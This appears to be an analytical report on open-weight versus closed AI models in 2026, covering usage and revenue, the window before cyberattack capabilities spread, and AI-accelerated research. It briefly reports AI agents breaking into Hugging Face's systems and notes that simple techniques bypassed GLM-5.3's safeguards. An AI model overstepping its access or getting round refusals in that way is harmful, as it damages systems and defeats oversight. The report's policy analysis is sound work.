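| All requests on OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | Chinese models 48%; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together 40.3% |
| All tokens on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | Chinese models at least 53% |
| Tokens passing through Vercel, a platform for developers | August 2026 | Open models over half, up from 13% in April |
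| Businesses that buy AI and are customers of the payments firm Ramp | July 2026 | 6.1% pay for a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January |

The 53 per cent is a minimum because it counts only the six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that these six accounted for 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion weekly tokens. Chinese models are also only a rough proxy for open-weight ones.

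The Ramp figures, from Fortune, are the best check on the others because they cover businesses in general rather than only developers who already use a platform with many models. They show much slower adoption, though they exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

OpenRouter's data also leaves out most of the market. According to Yicai Global, it excludes sales through developers' own services, cloud platforms, private systems and consumer apps. It therefore misses much of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, but also a great deal of open-weight use. The hosting company Fireworks alone handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis, compared with about 30 trillion a day on OpenRouter in late November. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* reports that in spring OpenRouter handled only about 3 trillion tokens a day, compared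 with 140 trillion a day in China.

Price alone doesn't explain why usage shifted in 2026. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter in the previous year. According to PaperAgent's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, open models had about a third of usage, mostly for role-play, and price had surprisingly little effect on how much people used a model. Chinese models have led OpenRouter in volume every week since around the start of May 2026. In RedMonk's view, open-weight models first became good enough just before that, in April. This fits the idea that buyers switch to a cheap model only once it can do the job.

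### Revenue that did not follow the traffic

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 45 per cent in the third, TechCentral.ie reports. Its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. But in early October Anthropic received only about 4 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, according to Dong-A Ilbo.

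This is less surprising given how little of the money goes through OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the platform's annualised revenue in July at $140 million and its fee at about 5 per cent of what customers spend. That implies customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year on all the models it offers, roughly 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the time.

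Cheap models also earn little per token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed a record 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a single week around the end of November. After discounts for text that hosts had already processed, input cost less than one cent per million tokens and output cost 65 cents, according to DonanımHaber. If nine tokens in ten were input, the hosts took in about $7 million. In the same week Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion tokens, a fifteenth as many. At the full input price for Opus, those tokens would have cost about $26 million. Similar discounts would lower that figure, and the higher price of output tokens would raise it.

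Vercel's figures for August show the same split between usage and spending. Open models processed more than half of the text, but Anthropic received almost two thirds of the spending. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by spending on OpenRouter and about fourth by tokens, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). Buyers were still paying a large premium for some tasks, even though an open-weight model only a few months behind was cheaper.

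Growth in total demand explains much of the rest. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in one week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in a week a year later. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion of those 210 trillion, more than two and a half times the whole platform's weekly volume a year earlier. American models could therefore lose most of their share and still be used much more. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told AFP that at the current growth in usage, even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI.

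Switching costs are harder to see in the results. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames the models. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable 5 had unpopular rules on keeping customers' data, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If he is right, many customers respond quickly to quality, which is evidence against strong lock-in. But the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in the same months and may also have contributed to the slowdown, as may Anthropic's own price cut. Anthropic's run rate jumped by $10 billion in October, when GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight models were still on the market.

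Much of the effect may not have arrived yet. Companies need time to test a new model, and only a small share of Ramp's customers pay for open-model hosting. Some buyers have a strong reason to look for alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

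### Do strong open models deter investment?

After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former adviser to President Trump, wrote that open-weight models were "decelerationist" because they "deter AI capex" (spending on data centres and chips). Under the cost-recovery formula, halving the lag halves what a developer can afford to spend on an advance. If investors expect rivals to copy every advance within weeks, they have less reason to fund the next one, and with fewer advances funded, open-weight developers will have less to copy.

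Ball also suggested that the government could create regulatory doubt about Chinese open-weight models, though he later said he meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable". He wrote that the leading closed developers were already a duopoly in model revenue and wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to News Anyway. Sacks was objecting to the proposed remedy and the motive behind it, but Ball could still be right about investment even if OpenAI stands to gain from less competition.

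Tunguz disagrees with Ball on economic grounds, arguing that competition usually speeds up innovation. The formula partly supports him, because a short lag also makes it costly to stop investing. A developer with a 12-month lead can pause for a few months and keep much of its premium, while one with a three-month lead would lose all of it. Short lags therefore push developers to keep investing while they expect each advance to pay for itself, and to give up once they don't.

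Anthropic has kept investing so far. Mowshowitz reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That is a profit of about $1.8 billion, excluding some costs, at a time when the general lag was around three to five months. NDTV Profit reports that the company has also disclosed spending commitments of $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due within a year of 30 September, equal to almost nine tenths of the company's October run rate.

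Whether the larger sum pays off depends heavily on future margins. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet*, the Financial Times calculated that Anthropic would need about $602 billion in annual revenue to earn a 20 per cent return on $1 trillion of commitments. That is more than seven times its October run rate, and it assumes an operating margin of 40 per cent. If competition from open-weight models held the margin to 20 per cent, the required revenue would double to about $1.2 trillion. The newspaper called its figure an illustration, partly because the calculation treats payments spread over about 15 years as money already invested.

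Investors did become more cautious. Shareholders had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic in mid-August, but the company was aiming for about $1 trillion when it set its price range. A lower valuation makes it more expensive to raise money for new models, which is consistent with Ball's argument. But TechCentral.ie links investors' caution to slower growth, and nobody has shown how much of that slowdown came from open-weight models.

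Ball's claim is weakest for AI investment as a whole, because open-weight models need data centres too. Nvidia offers its open models mainly to sell more chips, as Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out. DeepSeek, which had never taken outside investment before June, has since raised about 150 billion yuan. The largest part will pay for its own data centres, according to OhmyNews.

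## How long defenders have before a capability spreads

A short lag limits both what closed developers can earn and how long everyone else has to prepare for a dangerous capability. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model almost as good at turning a flaw into a working attack.

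### The argument for a preparation window

The *preparation window* is the time between a dangerous capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. The argument for relying on it has four steps:

1. The capability appears first in a closed model.
2. The developer can limit who uses that model.
3. Defenders use the time to find and fix weaknesses.
4. An open-weight model reaches the same level, and the limits stop working for good.

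*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first. The paper expresses a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer invests in training compute and f is how efficiently that money turns into performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the leaders move ahead too (the performance effect).

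Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every six months. A leader spends $1.6 billion on training and a smaller developer spends $100 million. After two years, the smaller developer can afford the model the leader had at the start, but the leader's unchanged budget now buys a model that would have cost $25.6 billion two years earlier. The old capability has spread, and the leader will probably still be the first to discover the next one. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell about this fast, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

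Publishing the weights spreads a capability much faster than falling costs do, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else pays only to run the model. How long defenders have therefore depends much more on the strongest developer willing to publish than on attackers' budgets.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have before a capability spreads. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Governments can track the few computing clusters large enough to train frontier models, but keeping a fixed capability scarce gets harder every year because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper.

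Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss more bombs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

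Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer for defence instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls for more work on adaptation, alongside limits on what models can do. Toner's buffer begins once people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer, as do delays before open release.

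Defenders have enough time if

time they need ≤ warning before the closed model appears + preparation window + time attackers need once the weights are out

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. She also points out that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

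### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered $100 million in free usage, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. Anthropic's own preparation began before the announcement, when it spent several weeks using the model to find thousands of unknown flaws.

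The programme, called Project Glasswing, grew to about 200 organisations. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Repairs also sped up. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

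The effect also appeared in public records. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that major organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. That is far fewer than the 10,000 that Glasswing's members had found by then. The counts cover different organisations, and a flaw can be fixed without an entry in the public catalogue, but the difference suggests that organisations were finding flaws faster than they were fixing them.

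Some researchers doubted that only Mythos Preview had the capability. The security company AISLE gave eight other models the code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected it. One was OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results were much less consistent on the OpenBSD flaw, where gpt-oss-120b did very well but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

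AISLE's test leaves out much of the work, because the researchers had already picked out the faulty code. Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole operating system and then build an attack. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Code at spotting a common kind of access flaw, for about 17 cents per flaw found. But Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media in July that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at producing working attacks (*More Mythos-like models are coming*).

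Limiting access to one model also does little if rivals sell something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it did almost as well in AISI's simulated network attack. But OpenAI could filter requests and ban customers, so a few companies still controlled the capability.

### Had an open-weight model caught up by December?

Counted from 7 April, AISI's lag of four to seven months suggests that open-weight models would match the frontier of that date between early August and early November. AISI warned against using its figure this way. It had compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February, and called the result "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

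The strongest candidate was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August, about 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Z.ai compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which is later and stronger than the original Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was well ahead on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, but GLM-5.3 is a closer match for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Who tested the open-weight model |
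|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 57.2% | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 57.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 74.7% | Moonshot AI |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | AISI and CAISI |

A difference of six successes in 410 attempts is too small to show that Mythos Preview was better at this task. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The paper was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

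The US government's estimate is also consistent with this. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, about four months before GLM-5.3.

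Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks from Anthropic's own test of attacks on compiled programs. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all 100. The success rate is low, but it supports the view that GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that the previous open-weight leader lacked.

The evidence on long attacks is weaker. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network. The earlier version completed the attack in three of ten runs and the later one in six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones was close to the earlier version's result and well below the later version's, but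 ten runs are too few for a precise comparison.

GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate assessments. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GLM-5.3 trailed by eight to nine months on this test. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it in December 2026 or January 2027.

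By early December, an open-weight model had practically matched Mythos Preview at building attacks on known browser flaws. No independent test had shown an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on a complete attack against a network. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have done better than GLM-5.3, but its high score comes from its own developer, Moonshot AI.

Defenders had just under five months before the ability to build exploits spread, which is within AISI's range. Dennison was right in July that no open-weight model was close, but his assessment was out of date by the end of August.

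### A fix can show attackers where to look

Finding a software flaw protects users only after the developer fixes it and they install the update. Until then, the fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Firefox is especially exposed because its code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive the update.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. This work had previously required scarce experts, so the barrier for an ordinary criminal group is now much lower.

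According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had earlier produced similar results, building eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Windows source code is not public, so keeping code private doesn't remove the problem.

Even a smaller open-weight model can do some of this work. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 Flash by giving it public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model produced a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. By the formula above, attackers would need less than a day after getting the weights, at least for flaws like these.

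The many fixes that came out of Project Glasswing therefore protect people who update quickly and may increase the danger for those who don't. If half of the machines that are still vulnerable install a fix each month, about 4 per cent remain exposed after 143 days. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, 58 per cent remain exposed after the same period. These figures assume the fix was available on the first day of the window. For a flaw found in late May, defenders have only about three months.

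Browsers usually update themselves, but a hospital may have to check that an update won't disrupt a medical device, so a window long enough to patch browsers could be far too short for hospitals. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argues that frontier models can already find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part left is deploying the fixes.

Defenders with access to the best closed models should have better tools. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about two to three times as long as an open-weight model can. That helps defenders find and repair flaws, but machines remain vulnerable until their owners install the repairs.

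Some preparation doesn't depend on finding every flaw. Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security as well as AI-assisted defences. Such measures also help against attacks nobody foresaw, but they take longer than using a model to check a program's code for flaws.

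### From data centres to home computers

Most people who use the largest open-weight models have to rent them from a hosting company. That company can ask who its customers are and close accounts, so a little control remains after the model is released. That control disappears once a model of similar ability can run on a home computer.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. At that pace, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on home hardware by about April 2027. Toner had given a somewhat longer estimate, saying that capabilities often take "only a couple of years" to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip.

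The estimate covers general AI performance, but small models can be much better at some tasks than others, as the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were. Hacking skill could therefore reach home computers later than estimated. GLM-5.3 Flash is still too large for them, because its 320 billion parameters take up about 160 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, several times the memory of a consumer graphics card.

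Criminal groups and governments that can afford servers can use a model as soon as its weights are released, so defenders have only until then to prepare for them. The move to home hardware matters more for people with little money or expertise, who are far more numerous but less likely to succeed at a complicated attack. It also lets small organisations run a defensive tool without sending data to anyone.

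### Biology needs a longer window

Even with an AI model's help, an attacker who wants to use a virus or a bacterium needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and attempts can fail for reasons that a text description doesn't cover. Others can also intervene at the physical steps. A company that makes DNA to order, for instance, can screen requests and refuse suspicious ones even if the customer has an unrestricted AI model. Biology therefore has something closer to the physical bottleneck that made nuclear controls workable.

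Defences also take longer to put in place. Toner's examples include vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Mozilla could fix hundreds of bugs in a month and send the same update to users worldwide, but a government can't copy a vaccine factory that way, and a vaccine still has to go through trials first.

In cybersecurity, a leader can use its stronger model to find flaws before attackers exploit them using weaker ones. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, making defence difficult even with the better model.

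Attackers and defenders therefore both need more time in biology than in cybersecurity, and nobody has measured whose extra delay is longer. A five-month lag would matter less in biology if laboratory work takes an attacker another year, but it would be far too short if models made that work easy while vaccines still took years.

Starting early is more important when defences are slow. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was close to giving such help. Without a measured lag in biology, governments don't know what end date to plan for.

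### Open models as a defence

Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, so the case shows that a defender can benefit from a model well behind the frontier.

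A defender might also want its own copy of an open-weight model. AISI notes that organisations can host such a model privately and keep their data away from its provider. A closed service may refuse material that looks like an attack, even if the customer is trying to stop one. Project Glasswing reached only about 200 organisations, while an open-weight model is available to any hospital or local authority that can run it or pay for hosting.

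Other defenders have also found uses for these models. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The network equipment company Cisco has published Antares, a family of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code. Fasano and colleagues criticised the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that its abilities can also benefit defenders.

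Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated. A ransomware group can change its methods in a week, he says, but a hospital can't. His objection is mainly about speed, since even if both sides have the same model, the side that can act on its results sooner gains more from it. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Attackers appear interested in open-weight models. After GLM-5.2 came out, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither report shows how much additional damage open-weight models have caused,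 since attackers also have older tools and can misuse closed models.

Delangue's case is most convincing for organisations with security staff, which can put a model to work at once. Hospitals and similar organisations may know about a flaw for months before they can repair it, so Papadatos's case is most convincing for them. They would benefit more from having more time before attackers get the model than from getting it on the same day.

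### Safety steps before an open release

Z.ai tried to give defenders slightly more time by withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

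The two-week delay makes up about a tenth of the 143 days between the Mythos announcement and the release of the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to fix flaws the partners find using the model, but it is not enough for most of the preparations Toner describes.

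Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the published weights. Even with it, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards.

Moonshot AI tried to limit the capability itself by removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user can't unlock knowledge the model never acquired. But if the company's reported ExploitBench score is right, a model may learn much of what it needs for attacks from ordinary programming data, which developers can't leave out without ruining the product. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

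A developer could instead decide how openly to release each model after testing it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, so that only vetted users might get a model with dangerous abilities, while anyone could download a safer one. They note that the industry has no common standard for these decisions. One company can therefore publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

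## Whether a fixed lag still disperses power if AI progress accelerates

If AI progress accelerates, the leading companies' advantage can grow even while open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, because models improve more in each month. This weakens one argument for open weights, which is that a short lag keeps power dispersed. On that argument, a company may hold a new capability alone for a few months, but nobody keeps a lasting advantage because anyone can then download a model that has it.

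### What four months is worth

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, and open-weight models are L months behind. The frontier doubles L/d times in L months, so the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

advantage = 2^(L/d)

scaling01 puts the current doubling time in software engineering at about four months. A four-month lag is then a factor of 2, and a seven-month lag a factor of about 3.4. If the doubling time fell to one month, a four-month lag would be a factor of 16.

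Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. At today's pace, a model four months behind one with a 16-hour time horizon can do eight-hour tasks. If time horizons doubled every month, it could do only one-hour tasks.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
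| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

The same lag already means a larger capability gap than it used to. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a change from doubling every seven months to doubling every three and a half, so a seven-month lag now means a fourfold gap in time horizon instead of a twofold one. The post also discusses a possible return to the slower pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration in METR's data, 40 per cent, which would make the gap about 2.6-fold. On the ECI, progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, so a given lag now corresponds to almost twice as many points.

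However, the lag might shrink as progress speeds up. If followers lag because they have a constant fraction of the leaders' effective compute, and both start improving twice as fast, the doubling time and the lag both halve. The ratio of lag to doubling time (L/d) is then unchanged, so the leaders keep the same advantage.

The advantage grows if the leaders speed up more than the followers, or if part of the delay can't be shortened. Anson Ho roughly estimates that training a model with a new idea takes three months. If capabilities doubled every month, that delay alone would put the leaders ahead by a factor of 8. Z.ai's two-week safety delay for GLM-5.3 corresponds to about 8 per cent growth in task length at today's pace, but would correspond to about 38 per cent if capabilities doubled monthly.

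### When good enough is enough

A model that can do tasks 16 times as long doesn't make its owner 16 times as powerful. Many purposes require only a fixed level of ability. A newspaper that wants to search a million leaked documents can do so once an open-weight model is good enough, even if a closed model could do much more.

Faster progress helps in such cases. If the frontier reaches the necessary level in one year instead of two, an open-weight model four months behind reaches it after 16 months instead of 28. The same four-month lag becomes a larger gap in the length of tasks the models can do, but this makes no difference to the newspaper.

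The same reasoning applies to some dangerous capabilities. Once a criminal can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack, any computer without the fix is at risk, even if a closed model could build the attack faster. A short lag therefore spreads harmful abilities as reliably as useful ones.

Relative ability matters more when people compete for the same thing. If an attacker and a defender search the same program for an unknown flaw, whoever finds it first can exploit or fix it. Two companies trying to build the next generation of AI are also racing, and the leader can use its better model to stay ahead.

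### The lead before release

Developers can use a model before they release it, so the public lag understates their advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, according to scaling01, who cites the model's system card. The version they used may not have been exactly the one announced.

GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, arrived 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 185 days after 24 February. With capabilities doubling every four months, counting from the earlier date raises the advantage from a factor of about 2.3 to about 2.9.

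Such delays are not new. SemiAnalysis puts them at 218 days for GPT-4 and an estimated 114 days for Claude Fable 5. But a shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean a smaller private advantage if progress is also faster. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, 218 days amounted to a factor of 2. At today's faster pace, 114 days amount to about 1.9.

The private lead matters most for people outside AI companies, who have to wait for a release. It matters less between developers, because Moonshot AI and Z.ai can also use their own models before publishing the weights.

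Anthropic's private lead probably continued through the autumn. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 had finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later that month, may be one of the three under another name.

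### How AI research could widen the gap

A leading developer can use its best model to build the next one. If the new model is better at research, it speeds up work on its successor, creating a feedback loop that Ho expects to become important within a few years. Leaders have better models than their competitors and can run more copies of them, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

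Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be to accelerate progress without additional researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort to improve it both seem to have tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The condition therefore holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

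Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven ECI points. Tripling it again in the same amount of time takes about three times the research effort. If AI that scores seven points higher triples that effort, progress continues at the same pace without more people or chips, and progress accelerates if the effort more than triples.

The best available figure implies that a gain of seven points on the ECI would not quite double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when the benefit of AI was not clearly above zero, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which compounds to about 1.8 times over seven points. The fourfold figure is very likely too high.

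However, the benefit per ECI point is probably rising. The Indian Express reports that METR's informal polls and interviews suggest Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model feel about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. That is twice what they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, this doubling would mean a gain of more than 15 per cent per point if the new model were less than about five points better.

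The twelvefold figure is hard to take at face value, because employees may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, and faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run. Estimates of how much researchers' work must speed up to double the overall pace of progress range from about fivefold to about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about fivefold and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying around eightfold. Anthropic estimated about fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. A twelvefold speed-up would be more than enough by the first two estimates but far too little by Anthropic's.

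The gap between open and closed models could widen long before the loop sustains itself, as long as the leaders benefit more than the followers. Suppose open-weight models start four months behind, the frontier begins to move twice as fast, and the followers keep their old pace. After a year, the lag has grown to eight months, and the followers would need 16 months to reach the frontier's current level. Frontier models can then handle tasks 16 times as long as open-weight models can, up from twice as long at the start.

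Followers benefit from AI too. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI experiments run efficiently on chips. Any developer with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and use it for this work, which should make it harder for the leaders to keep all the benefits of automated research to themselves.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

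Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

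The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still speed up research only a little if the rest had to wait for experiments or human decisions.

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, a guess it called substantially uncertain.

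The main published evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which METR suggests is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

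Outsiders can't check most of the case that AI R&D is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had also read the public and private versions of an August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

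The acceleration could have had a more ordinary cause. In the spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows how much a single point can matter, since growth on Anthropic's index jumps from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.6. METR had more models to study and was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025.

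Constraints on research could still stop the process. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of good data and of compute for experiments, and diminishing returns as the easiest improvements run out. METR saw no evidence that such limits would hold research back within 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

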